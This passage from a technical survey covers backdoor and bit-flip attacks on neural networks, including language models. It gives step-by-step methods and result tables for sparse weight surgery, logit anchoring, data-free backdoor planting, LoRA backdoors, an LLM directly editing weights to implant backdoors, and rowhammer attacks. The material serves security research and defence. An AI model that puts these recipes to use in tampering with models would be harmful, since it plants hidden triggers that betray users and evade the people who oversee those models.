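| Selection by contribution | 1,000 | 93.75 | 98.07 | 0.807 |
| Dynamic | 500 | 94.01 | 98.25 | 0.819 |
| Dynamic | 100 | 93.65 | 97.97 | 0.829 |
| Dynamic | 10 | 92.76 | 96.87 | 0.736 |
| Dynamic | 3 | 91.47 | 95.51 | 0.683 |
| Dynamic | 2 | 86.38 | 86.02 | 0.489 |
| Dynamic | 1 | 92.88 | 10.50 | 0.761 |

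With 500 weights, the dynamic method lost 0.3 points of success rate and preserved the original accuracy. By the same arithmetic as before, about 100 images went from right to wrong, a third as many as after unlimited fine-tuning. Changing only three weights still gave a 95.5% success rate. Three 32-bit weights contain 96 bits, so gradient training can in principle get close to the flip counts of bit-level attacks. But these are floating-point weights that can take almost any value, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the result holds after quantisation.

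The CIFAR-10 comparison may make the limited methods look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues froze the stored averages in the network's normalisation layers for the surgery methods, but don't mention doing so for the baseline. If the baseline updated those averages on data in which half the examples contained the trigger, that alone could have changed some of its predictions.

The text experiments avoid this problem, because BERT, the language model they use, has no such averages. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, with the rare word "cf" as the trigger, Zhang and colleagues report:

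| Method | Weights changed | Accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 93.59 | – | – |
| Unlimited fine-tuning | 110 million | 93.26 | 100.0 | 0.697 |
| Random selection | 10 million | 93.66 | 100.0 | 0.885 |
| Random selection | 1 million | 93.51 | 100.0 | 0.910 |
| Random selection | 100,000 | 65.68 | 55.84 | 0.143 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 22.2 million | 91.82 | 11.22 | 0.758 |
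| Dynamic | 1,000 | 93.49 | 100.0 | 0.941 |

Random selection is the best test of whether the number of weights matters in itself, because nothing else about the training changes. Reducing the number of weights changed from 110 million to 1 million raised consistency from 0.697 to 0.910 without reducing success. Reducing it again to 100,000 ruined the network. Yet the dynamic method needed only 1,000, so which weights change matters at least as much as how many. More than half of its 1,000 were in the embedding of "cf", the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Ordinary reviews rarely contain "cf", so changing its embedding rarely affects them. The third weight in the earlier toy example worked the same way.

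Zhang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument about the perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of $d$ weights. If the attacker may change $m$ of them, the VC dimension of the reachable classifiers lies between $m$ and $2(m+1)\log_2\frac{ed}{m+1}$, provided $m$ is well below $d$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that these classifiers can label in every possible way. With 512 weights and 10 changes, it is at most 153, compared with 512 when every weight can change. Restricting the number of changes therefore limits the variety of behaviour the attacker can produce but not the damage, as the single bias attack shows.

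The attacker also does not need gradient training to set the chosen weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes changing a subset of the weights by hand, using 50 to 250 sample inputs. These attacks had a success rate of at least 96% and reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 3%.

### A penalty that holds the outputs in place

Limits on the weights protect the network's answers only indirectly. An attacker with a copy of the original network can protect them directly, by recording its logits on clean inputs and penalising any departure from them. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, a paper with the same lead author as the surgery study, call this logit anchoring. For a clean input $x$ and $C$ classes, the penalty is

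$$L_{\text{anchor}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \big(s_i(x;\theta') - s_i(x;\theta)\big)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,L(\text{clean and triggered data}) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{anchor}}(\text{clean data}).$$

Suppose the original network gives an image of a dog logits of 9 for dog, 6 for cat and 2 for ship, and the changed network gives 8, 6 and 3. The label is still "dog", so the fault sneaking attack's penalty would be zero. The anchoring penalty is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which reflects the drop in dog's lead over the other classes. It is also stricter than necessary, since adding 1 to all three logits would give a penalty of 3 without changing any of the network's probabilities.

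In the main experiments, the attacker has 640 training images or 64 training sentences. The baseline is fine-tuning on the same data with no penalty. The last row shows a separate run with the full training set.

| Dataset and data held | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Accuracy: anchoring | Success: fine-tuning | Success: anchoring | Consistency: fine-tuning | Consistency: anchoring |
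|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 640 images | 94.72 | 93.58 | 94.41 | 97.63 | 97.28 | 0.697 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100, 640 images | 78.79 | 75.90 | 78.30 | 96.30 | 94.10 | 0.775 | 0.916 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 640 images | 66.27 | 53.39 | 55.42 | 90.05 | 88.39 | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| IMDB, 64 sentences | 93.59 | 78.91 | 84.85 | 99.96 | 99.88 | 0.350 | 0.470 |
| SST-2, 64 sentences | 92.32 | 87.61 | 88.53 | 99.77 | 99.66 | 0.676 | 0.707 |
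| CIFAR-10, full training set | 94.72 | 94.79 | 94.93 | 99.35 | 99.32 | 0.739 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning's accuracy loss comes entirely from the shortage of data and disappears with the full training set. With the same 640 images, anchoring recovers about three-quarters of the loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, it recovers only two of the thirteen points lost. The 640 images include only about three for each of the dataset's 200 classes, and a penalty on clean inputs can protect only the behaviour that those inputs exercise.

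More data did not remove the instance-wise side effects. Fine-tuning on the full training set left accuracy slightly above the original, but a consistency of 0.739 implies that roughly 260 of 10,000 test images switched between right and wrong, in about equal numbers each way. Anchoring reduces this switching but barely changes accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, anchoring raised accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered attack success by 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to maximise the sum of accuracy and success, which rose by 5.9 points on IMDB and by less than one point on the other datasets. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the original behaviour, but success falls if it is too large.

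They also compared anchoring with three penalties on the weights: the squared distance moved ($\ell_2$); elastic weight consolidation, which charges more for moving weights that matter to the original task; and a surgery method. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 640 images:

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Consistency | Distance moved ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.58 | 97.63 | 0.697 | 1.510 |
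| Squared distance | 93.68 | 93.48 | 0.729 | 0.879 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 93.81 | 95.20 | 0.739 | 1.420 |
| Surgery | 93.89 | 97.67 | 0.752 | 1.449 |
| Logit anchoring | 94.41 | 97.28 | 0.859 | 1.331 |

Penalising distance nearly halved how far the weights moved, but success fell by four points and accuracy was only a tenth of a point higher. With the full training set, anchoring moved the weights slightly further than plain fine-tuning (2.233 compared with 2.109) and still gave better consistency. Distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a change affects the network's outputs on other inputs. The surgery result probably understates how well that approach can work, because the setting listed for it is a penalty strength, which suggests the $\ell_1$ version was used rather than the much better dynamic one.

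### Why fine-tuning stays close to the original weights

Unlimited fine-tuning moved the weights by about 2 in the full-data experiment, while training a backdoored network from random weights ended 44 away from the original. Zhang and colleagues explain why fine-tuning goes no further. A trained network sits near a minimum of its loss on clean data, where the gradient is zero. After a small change $\delta$, that gradient becomes approximately $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on triggered data, and $\eta$ the amount of triggered data relative to clean data. Training settles where the two pulls cancel:

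$$H\delta + \eta g = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta = -\eta H^{-1} g.$$

To the same approximation, the loss on triggered data falls by $\eta\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g$ and the loss on clean data rises by $\frac{1}{2}\eta^2 g^{\top} H^{-1} g$. Halving $\eta$ therefore halves the fall in triggered loss but cuts the rise in clean loss to a quarter. The factor $H^{-1}$ also makes the weights move further in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat. A trigger in a blank corner of the image, or a rare word, provides such directions because moving the weights along them hardly affects the output on clean inputs.

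This also suggests why missing data hurt. If the attacker has only 640 images, $H$ describes the curvature on those images alone, and many directions that are steep on other images will look flat. Nothing in fine-tuning then discourages moving the weights in those directions.

An attacker who replaces the file also benefits from staying close to the original because the backdoor is then harder to remove by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on 2,000 clean samples. This fully removed the backdoor from a network trained from scratch, only partly removed it from one backdoored by ordinary fine-tuning, and failed against the anchored network. A stronger repair method, which also trains the network to imitate a clean one, removed nearly all of the backdoor from the last two.

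### Low-rank limits in newer models

Work on large language models more often limits the rank of the change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the attacker or developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change, $\Delta W = BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Every entry of $W$ can still change by any amount, but the entries can't all change independently.

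Most of the evidence comes from poisoned training data, so it concerns how easily a network learns a backdoor under limited training and doesn't directly test weight attacks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* They use the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the network's gradients on two inputs, which measures how much a training step on one input affects the output on the other. Earlier sections call this effect spill-over. They conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to poisoning that only lowers accuracy. Their proofs assume infinitely wide networks, though they report that experiments agree.

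*SCOUT* (2025), a study of defences against poisoning, found the same difference for backdoors. Full fine-tuning gave higher attack success than LoRA, and its clean accuracy was 6.3 points higher on average. The tightest limits in Garg and colleagues' experiments also lowered both attack success and accuracy.

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) argues that backdoors are harder to implant in image generators with updates of rank 4 to 16, because such updates favour smooth changes over sharp distinctions between similar prompts. The backdoor must make "a cool car" produce a cat while "a car" still produces a car. But the limit does not rule backdoors out. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned data can reliably implant them in language-model adapters, the small files that hold only the low-rank change.

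A finished backdoor can also occupy only a small part of a network. *SafeSeek* (2026) traced backdoors in two language models of about 8 billion parameters to less than 4% of the parameters. For a backdoor that bypasses the models' safety training, removing those parameters cut attack success to about 6%. This is much less sparse than the 1,000 weights that sufficed in BERT, but *SafeSeek* searched for the backdoors after training, which had not limited their size.

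A low rank can even increase side effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, here writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more broadly. In a 32-billion-parameter model, raising the rank improved learning of the narrow fault and reduced the broad misbehaviour, bringing the results closer to those of full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a higher rank leaves enough freedom to build a separate mechanism for the narrow fault. The effect did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold for low-rank training in general.

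## Retraining a network without its original training data

An attacker may not have even the 640 images that logit anchoring needed. Developers often release a trained network's weights but keep its training data private, for example because the data are medical records or photographs of people. Researchers have planted backdoors without the original data, some by retraining the network on reconstructed or unrelated inputs and others by editing the weights without any training.

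### Damage without data

An attacker who only wants to break the network doesn't need to preserve its correct outputs, and so doesn't need clean data. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write to the stored weights but has no data and can't run the network on any input. The method flips the sign bits of a few large floating-point weights. Flipping the sign bit turns a weight $w$ into $-w$, a change of $2|w|$, so the largest weights change the most.

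In image networks, the method favours early layers, because an error there affects every later layer. It also flips at most one weight in each convolution kernel (a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image), because a second flip can undo the first. Suppose a kernel has weights of 2 and −2 on two neighbouring pixels with values 1 and 0.9. Flipping the first weight changes the kernel's output by −4. Flipping the second adds 3.6, leaving a change of only −0.4.

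Galil and colleagues removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet with two sign flips, and with two flips they reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model, from 78% to 0%. They chose which bits to flip from the weights alone. The choice matters, since even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. Planting a backdoor is harder than destroying accuracy because the attacker has to avoid affecting the network's other behaviour.

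### Reconstructing inputs from the network

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, use the network itself to replace the missing data. (They are a different team from the one behind the 2017 attacks.) Their main example is VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people. For each person, the attacker creates an image that the network recognises as that person with high confidence. The search starts from an average of many faces in an unrelated public dataset and changes the pixels by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed:

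$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \nabla_x \big(1 - p_c(x)\big)^2,$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the network's confidence that image $x$ shows person $c$. After each step, the attacker smooths the image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The resulting images usually look nothing like the people they represent, but they still work as auxiliary images because they record which inputs the network assigns to each class. Smoothing the images helps because the network might otherwise learn to rely on pixel noise during retraining. In one test, clean accuracy after the attack was 71.4% with smoothing and 69.7% without it.

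Reconstruction takes longer for networks with more classes, because each class needs its own image. Reconstructing the data for VGG-Face took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) on a laptop, although Liu and colleagues also write that the whole attack takes less than a day.

### Choosing the trigger and the layers to retrain

The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, selects a neuron, and adjusts the trigger's pixels until that neuron gives a high output. Some neurons hardly respond to any trigger, so Liu and colleagues pick the one whose connections from the previous layer have the largest sum of absolute weights. In a test on VGG-Face, the trigger raised the output of a neuron selected this way from 0 to 107 but left a randomly chosen one at 0. After retraining, the attack with the selected neuron succeeded 91.6% of the time and the network had 71.7% clean accuracy,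 compared with 47.4% and 57.3% for the random neuron. TBT later optimised a trigger in the same way, but for many features at once.

The attacker then mainly has to strengthen that neuron's connections to the target class, which limits side effects, as in TBT. An arbitrary logo would weakly activate many neurons, so the attacker would have to increase many weights.

To retrain the network, the attacker uses each reconstructed image twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. Only the layers after the selected neuron change. A middle layer usually works best, because a neuron too close to the input responds to only a small part of the trigger, and one too close to the output leaves few weights to retrain. When Liu and colleagues optimised the trigger for the target class's own output instead of the selected neuron, the attack's success rate on VGG-Face's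 original images fell from 100% to 18.7%, with clean accuracy at 78.0% in both cases.

### Accuracy with and without the reconstructed inputs

Liu and colleagues used the original datasets only to evaluate the changed networks. They also tested the trigger on similar data from other sources:

| Network's task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Success on original data (%) | Success on outside data (%) |
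|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Speech recognition | 99.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Age recognition | 55.8 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The researchers also attacked a network that steers a simulated car. Its steering error stayed at 0.018 on ordinary roads but rose to 0.393 when a billboard with the trigger was in sight, and the car eventually left the track.

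The accuracy loss depends heavily on the size of the trigger. On VGG-Face, clean accuracy was 55.2% with a trigger covering 4% of the image, 72.0% with one covering 7%, and 78.0% with one covering 10%. The original network also scored 78.0%, so retraining on reconstructed data preserved all the measured accuracy with the 10% trigger.

Before settling on this method, Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning VGG-Face without reconstructed images. They added the trigger to public photographs of other people and used incremental learning, which keeps the weights close to their original values. Clean accuracy was 73.5%, not much worse than with the full attack. The trigger worked on 99% of the outside photographs but on only 36% of photographs of people the network had been trained to recognise. The attack's success fell much more than the network's accuracy, but the test doesn't isolate the effect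 of leaving out the reconstructed images, because incremental learning also restricted how far the weights could move.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added the original datasets to the reconstructed data during retraining. VGG-Face's accuracy rose to 79.6%, above the original network's, but the attack's success rate on those images was only 67.2%. The other three networks in the table also became more accurate and less responsive to the trigger. The accuracy figures are too favourable because the evaluation used data that was included in the retraining, and Liu and colleagues describe the networks as overfitted. The attack may have succeeded less often because clean examples made up a larger share of the retraining data.

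### Planting a backdoor without training

In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) set a few weights by rule, without data or training, to create a path through the network that only the trigger can activate. The path uses one neuron, or one convolutional filter, in each layer before the output.

1. In the first layer, set the chosen neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger area.
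2. Give each trigger pixel its highest possible value if the neuron's weight on it is positive, and its lowest otherwise. This maximises the neuron's response.
3. Set the neuron's bias so that the trigger produces a small positive output $\lambda$, such as 0.1.
4. In each middle layer, make the chosen neuron depend only on the previous one in the path, and multiply the signal by $\gamma$.
5. In the output layer, give the path a weight of $\gamma$ for the target class and $-\gamma$ for every other class.

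Suppose the trigger covers three pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the first neuron's weights on them are 2, −3 and 1. The trigger (1, 0, 1) gives the largest sum, 3, so the attacker sets the bias to −2.9 to get an output of 0.1. A clean image with similar values (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) gives 2.3 − 2.9 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. If $\gamma$ is 10 and there are two middle layers, the trigger's signal grows from 0.1 to 10, then adds 100 to the target class's logit and subtracts 100 from the others.

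Cao and colleagues prove that the changed network gives exactly the same output as the original network with the path's neurons removed, on any input that doesn't activate the path. The attack therefore reduces accuracy only as much as removing one neuron per layer would, which is usually little in a wide network. Across all their datasets and models, the success rate was 100% and accuracy fell by less than 3%.

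The same property makes the backdoor hard to remove. When the path is inactive, its weights have a gradient of zero, so fine-tuning on clean images leaves them unchanged. The proof doesn't apply if some of the defender's images activate the path. The proofs about detection also don't apply if the defender inspects the weights, rather than only the network's outputs or its gradients with respect to the input. The backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning produced in the logit-anchoring study was less durable, and retraining on clean data partly removed it.

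In a more recent paper, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* by Wang, Lu and Li (2026), a language model edits the weights. It receives the target network's weights and a written description of the backdoor, but it has no examples from the task and can't run the network or calculate its gradients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved 100% success on all three targets: a small digit classifier, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that sorted news articles into four categories. It changed only six weights in the digit classifier.

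On the news task, Wang and colleagues compared these edits with fine-tuning on poisoned training data. They started from two clean versions of Qwen, one prepared by full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. The trigger worked every time in all four cases:

| Starting network | Attack | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | 94.79 | 94.02 | 493 million |
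| Full fine-tuning | Direct edit | 94.79 | 94.50 | 119,300 |
| LoRA | Poisoned fine-tuning | 95.35 | 94.86 | 478 million |
| LoRA | Direct edit | 95.35 | 95.16 | 564,740 |

An attacker can match poisoned fine-tuning by editing the network, without data and with far fewer changes. The two attacks differ in accuracy by only 23 to 36 articles out of 7,600, which is too few to show that editing is better. The method isn't yet reliable across the language models that do the editing. All five that Wang and colleagues tested could backdoor the digit classifier, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets.

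The trigger in the news task was the word "flag", which the editor could look up in the model's vocabulary. A patch of pixels has no vocabulary entry, which may make it harder to target. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which investigates direct edits to models that process both images and text, cites an earlier finding that image triggers are less stable than text triggers. *REDEditing* (2025) uses direct editing to plant backdoors in text-to-image models, replacing weights without training.

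### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Fine-tuning can also work with real data from a different task. The difficulty is that such data have no correct labels. A photograph of a face, for example, may not belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, solve this by using the original network's logits in place of labels. If $f$ is the original network and $f'$ the changed one, the attacker minimises

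$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{\tilde{x}} \ell\big(f'(\tilde{x}),\, t\big),$$

where $x$ is an unrelated input, $\tilde{x}$ is one with the trigger added and $t$ is the target class. The first term works like logit anchoring, but needs no inputs from the network's own task.

After each round of training, the attacker uses the unrelated data to measure the similarity of the old and new logits and the attack's success rate. The attacker then subtracts the success rate from the similarity, multiplies the result by 0.05, and adds it to $\lambda_1$. For example, if the similarity is 0.99 and the success rate is 0.59, $\lambda_1$ rises by 0.02, which puts slightly more weight on the backdoor. Training stops once both scores are high enough.

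CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 13.7 points with $\lambda_1$ fixed, but by about one point when Lv and colleagues adjusted it. Each adjustment is small, so the stopping rule may account for part of the improvement.

| Network and task | Substitute data | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | Faces | 80.56 | 80.22 | 100.00 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Faces | 70.52 | 70.16 | 99.31 |
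| Small convolutional network, traffic signs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 98.08 | 96.10 | 94.46 |
| VGG-Face, face recognition | Faces of other people | 79.08 | 77.22 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, without overlapping images | 90.38 | 89.37 | 99.71 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | News sentences | 83.55 | 81.70 | 100.00 |
| TabNet, income records | Forest records | 80.62 | 80.65 | 98.19 |

The success rates for the last two tasks overstate the attack's effect, because each task has only two classes and the original networks already gave the target answer for 51% and 60% of inputs with the trigger. Lv and colleagues also planted backdoors in an image generator and a captioning model, for which the 2018 reconstruction method doesn't work.

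On VGG-Face, with the same trigger for both attacks, the newer paper reports a loss of 2.2 points of accuracy for its own attack and 3.7 for the 2018 attack. But the 3.7 is measured from the starting accuracy of the newer paper's network, which was slightly higher. Measured from its own starting accuracy, the 2018 attack lost 2.6 points, so the two attacks did about equally well. The newer attack is much faster, at 14 minutes, though part of the speedup comes from using a graphics processor instead of a laptop.

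The loss function matters more than the choice of data. Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned both ImageNet networks on the same faces with the usual backdoor loss, which uses fixed labels. Accuracy fell to 0.1% and the backdoor's success rate was at least 99.95%, as would happen if the networks gave the target class for every image. Matching the original logits avoids this because that term of the loss has no effect until the backdoor starts to change the network's outputs. As in the 2021 comparison, the lack of the original training data doesn't fully explain the lost accuracy.

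### Which substitute data are good enough

Lv and colleagues compared three sets of images for the ImageNet networks: five real ImageNet images per class, faces, and collages of four faces each.

| Substitute images | ViT: accuracy lost (points) | ViT: success (%) | VGG16: accuracy lost (points) | VGG16: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.02 | 99.95 | 0.05 | 100.00 |
| Faces | 0.82 | 100.00 | 0.65 | 99.31 |
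| Collages of faces | 0.34 | 100.00 | 0.36 | 99.02 |

Retraining on real images from the task preserves slightly more accuracy, but retraining on collages still loses little, even though collages resemble ImageNet photographs less than single faces do. The collage accuracies are identical to the face accuracies in the main results, so one set may be mislabelled. In a separate test with faces, ViT loses about 2 points of accuracy.

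The attacker doesn't need many images either. Discarding 98% of the faces, mainly those most similar to others, left 3,255. This cut the training time from 72 hours to just over one hour and reduced ViT's accuracy by only another 0.1 points.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows more clearly how much the original training data help. Lv and colleagues planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 in three ways: with the original data and the usual loss, with CIFAR-100 images as substitute data and their own loss, and with the substitute data and a patch optimised by the 2018 method.

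| Patch size | Accuracy: original data (%) | Accuracy: substitute data (%) | Success: original data (%) | Success: substitute data (%) | Success: substitute data, optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 88.44 | 88.38 | 95.27 | 51.97 | 90.77 |
| 5 × 5 | 88.92 | 88.75 | 98.22 | 86.79 | 92.08 |
| 6 × 6 | 88.51 | 88.85 | 99.47 | 91.02 | 93.98 |
| 8 × 8 | 89.81 | 89.37 | 99.89 | 99.71 | 99.42 |

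Having the original data makes almost no difference to clean accuracy, but it makes a small trigger much more reliable. An attacker without the data might not notice that the trigger is less reliable on real images, because the 4 × 4 patch worked on 74% of the substitute images but only 52% of real CIFAR-10 images. Optimising the patch removes most of the disadvantage of not having the original data.

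For image classifiers, the substitute photographs can show subjects unrelated to the network's classes, as long as the loss preserves the original logits and the trigger is large or optimised. There is less evidence for text and tables, with only one network tested for each. All the substitutes were made from real photographs, sentences or records, so the results don't show that random noise would work. The networks were also small by current standards, and GPT-2 was the only language model among the main results. In both ImageNet networks, the attack retrained nearly every layer, which is practical for an attacker who can replace the model file but not for one who can flip only a few bits.

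## Attacks on real memory and the changes that hardware allows

An attacker who flips bits in a running machine's memory can't make most of the changes that fine-tuning produces, because only certain bits in a given memory chip can be flipped. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning the last layer of a small network required 2,238 bit flips, only one of which was possible in the memory they tested. Their own attack, which fine-tunes within the hardware's limits, planted a working backdoor in the same network with ten bit flips.

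### Which bits can flip

Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the machine refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer accesses one row of memory so often that neighbouring rows leak faster. If a capacitor loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on a machine that holds the network in the same memory, and never writes to the weights directly. A laser can also flip bits, but Roy and colleagues note that this requires specialised equipment and an opened chip, so it suits a device in the attacker's hands better than a distant server.

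Small manufacturing differences determine which memory cells are weak enough to flip, and the weak cells differ even between chips of the same model. In 128 MB of memory, Tol and colleagues found 381,962 weak cells, or 0.036% of the total. Each can flip only from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0. The operating system places data in memory in units called pages, each 4 KB, or 32,768 bits. Across 20 chips, the average number of weak cells per page ranged from 1 to 109.

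The attacker can't move the weak cells but can influence which part of the weight file ends up in which page. An attack therefore needs a page whose weak cells happen to be in the right positions. Suppose the attacker needs $k$ particular flips within one page and can choose among $N$ pages, each with $S$ bits and $n$ weak cells. Tol and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one page will do as

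$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}.$$

With 32,768 pages and 34 weak cells in each, the chance of finding a suitable page is almost 1 for one flip, 0.03 for two and 0.00003 for three. These estimates are too high, because the 381,962 weak cells average about 12 per page and only about half of them flip in the direction the attacker needs. With six usable cells per page, the chance is still above 0.99 for one flip but only about 0.001 for two. Tol and colleagues therefore allow their attack one flip per page.

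### Fine-tuning with one flip per page

Their method is gradient training on clean images and images with a trigger, as in the earlier backdoor attacks, with two extra limits. It works as follows:

1. Divide the weights, in the order in which memory holds them, into as many groups as there are flips. Each group covers at least one page.
2. In each group, select the weight with the largest gradient.
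3. Take a gradient step on the selected weights alone, and adjust the trigger in the same loop.
4. At intervals, cut each changed weight back to a single flip by keeping only the most significant of its changed bits.

Suppose training has moved a weight from 1101 to 1010. The last three bits differ, so the method keeps the first of these changes and undoes the other two, which gives 1001. The loss jumps each time the method undoes changes, but further training lowers it because the trigger and the other selected weights can compensate. Pruning during the search helped the fault sneaking attack in the same way.

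Tol and colleagues compared this method with TBT and with fine-tuning without a limit, either on the last layer or on the whole network. They also tested their own method without the fourth step, so that it changed one weight per group but could change any number of bits in that weight. All the networks stored 8-bit weights. Every method had 128 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,024 on ImageNet.

| Network and attack | Flips, simulated | Accuracy, simulated (%) | Success, simulated (%) | Flips, real memory | Accuracy, real memory (%) | Success, real memory (%) |
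|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (91.78% before)** | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 172,891 | 86.96 | 99.98 | 33 | 91.76 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 2,238 | 84.36 | 97.10 | 1 | 91.72 | 2.90 |
| TBT | 44 | 86.61 | 95.43 | 1 | 91.72 | 4.71 |
| Constrained, without step 4 | 22 | 90.09 | 99.55 | 5 | 91.79 | 14.40 |
| Constrained, full method | 10 | 91.24 | 94.62 | 10 | 89.04 | 92.67 |
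| **ResNet-50, ImageNet (76.13% before)** | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 359,516 | 73.98 | 99.11 | 129 | 66.43 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 93,778 | 68.43 | 96.52 | 12 | 73.77 | 0.09 |
| TBT | 543 | 75.60 | 99.98 | 1 | 73.78 | 0.10 |
| Constrained, without step 4 | 1,562 | 70.58 | 99.99 | 391 | 66.71 | 4.92 |
| Constrained, full method | 1,475 | 70.64 | 98.22 | 1,475 | 68.94 | 96.20 |

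Every attack works in simulation, but only the full constrained method works on real memory. On ImageNet, TBT kept five points more accuracy in simulation than the constrained method and had a higher success rate, although it does not work on real memory.

Fine-tuning fails on real memory mainly because it puts its changes where the chip can't make them. The number of flips doesn't explain the difference. In ResNet-50, the full constrained method makes 1,475 flips, far more than TBT's 543, and the chip can make all of them because they are spread over different pages. TBT's 44 flips in ResNet-20 are all in the last layer, which fits into a single page, so the chip can make only one. Without its fourth step, the constrained method needs only 22 flips in ResNet-20, but some of them are in the same weight, which reduces its success from 99.55% to 14.40%.

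The real-memory figures for the other attacks come from a calculation. Tol and colleagues compared the flips that each attack required with their map of weak cells and kept only the one with the largest gradient in each page. They didn't retrain the weights or refit the trigger afterwards. The low success rates therefore apply to attacks designed without considering the hardware, while the constrained method shows how well fine-tuning can perform when its training loop includes the hardware limit. All the methods had the same amount of clean data, so that doesn't explain the difference.

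Tol and colleagues report running their own attack on ResNet-20 in real memory, using rowhammer. It reached 89.04% accuracy and 92.67% success, slightly below the simulated figures because hammering a page also flips weak cells that the attacker didn't choose. In their introduction, they attribute the simulated figures, over 91% accuracy and 94% success, to the real run.

### One-flip backdoors and unintended flips

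If each additional flip is hard to place, an attacker would want a backdoor that needs only one. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) achieve this in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* for networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. Most earlier attacks fix the trigger and then search for bits to flip, whereas Li and colleagues choose the bit first. They pick a last-layer weight that hardly affects ordinary accuracy and that one flip in its exponent can increase substantially, then optimise a trigger that strongly activates the feature that weight multiplies.

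In their example, the flip changes the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises the feature from 0.1 to 10. The weight then adds 15 to the target class's logit. Without the flip, the trigger would still have added 7.5, half as much. On an ordinary image, the flip raises the weight's contribution only from 0.075 to 0.15. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) extends the idea to quantised networks, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

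These results depend on flipping one bit without changing any others, which real memory rarely allows. Roy and colleagues ran the one-flip attack on floating-point networks and Tol's attack on 8-bit networks, using three memory chips from different manufacturers. The table gives their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the floating-point network's accuracy was 93.34% before the attack.

| Chip | Pages with weak cells (%) | Tol's attack: pages hammered | Tol's attack: bits flipped | One-flip attack: accuracy (%) | One-flip attack: success (%) |
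|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 95 | 539 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| B | 36.7 | 112 | 3,409 | 52.5 | 85.6 |
| C | 60.9 | 105 | 3,341 | 66.7 | 70.1 |

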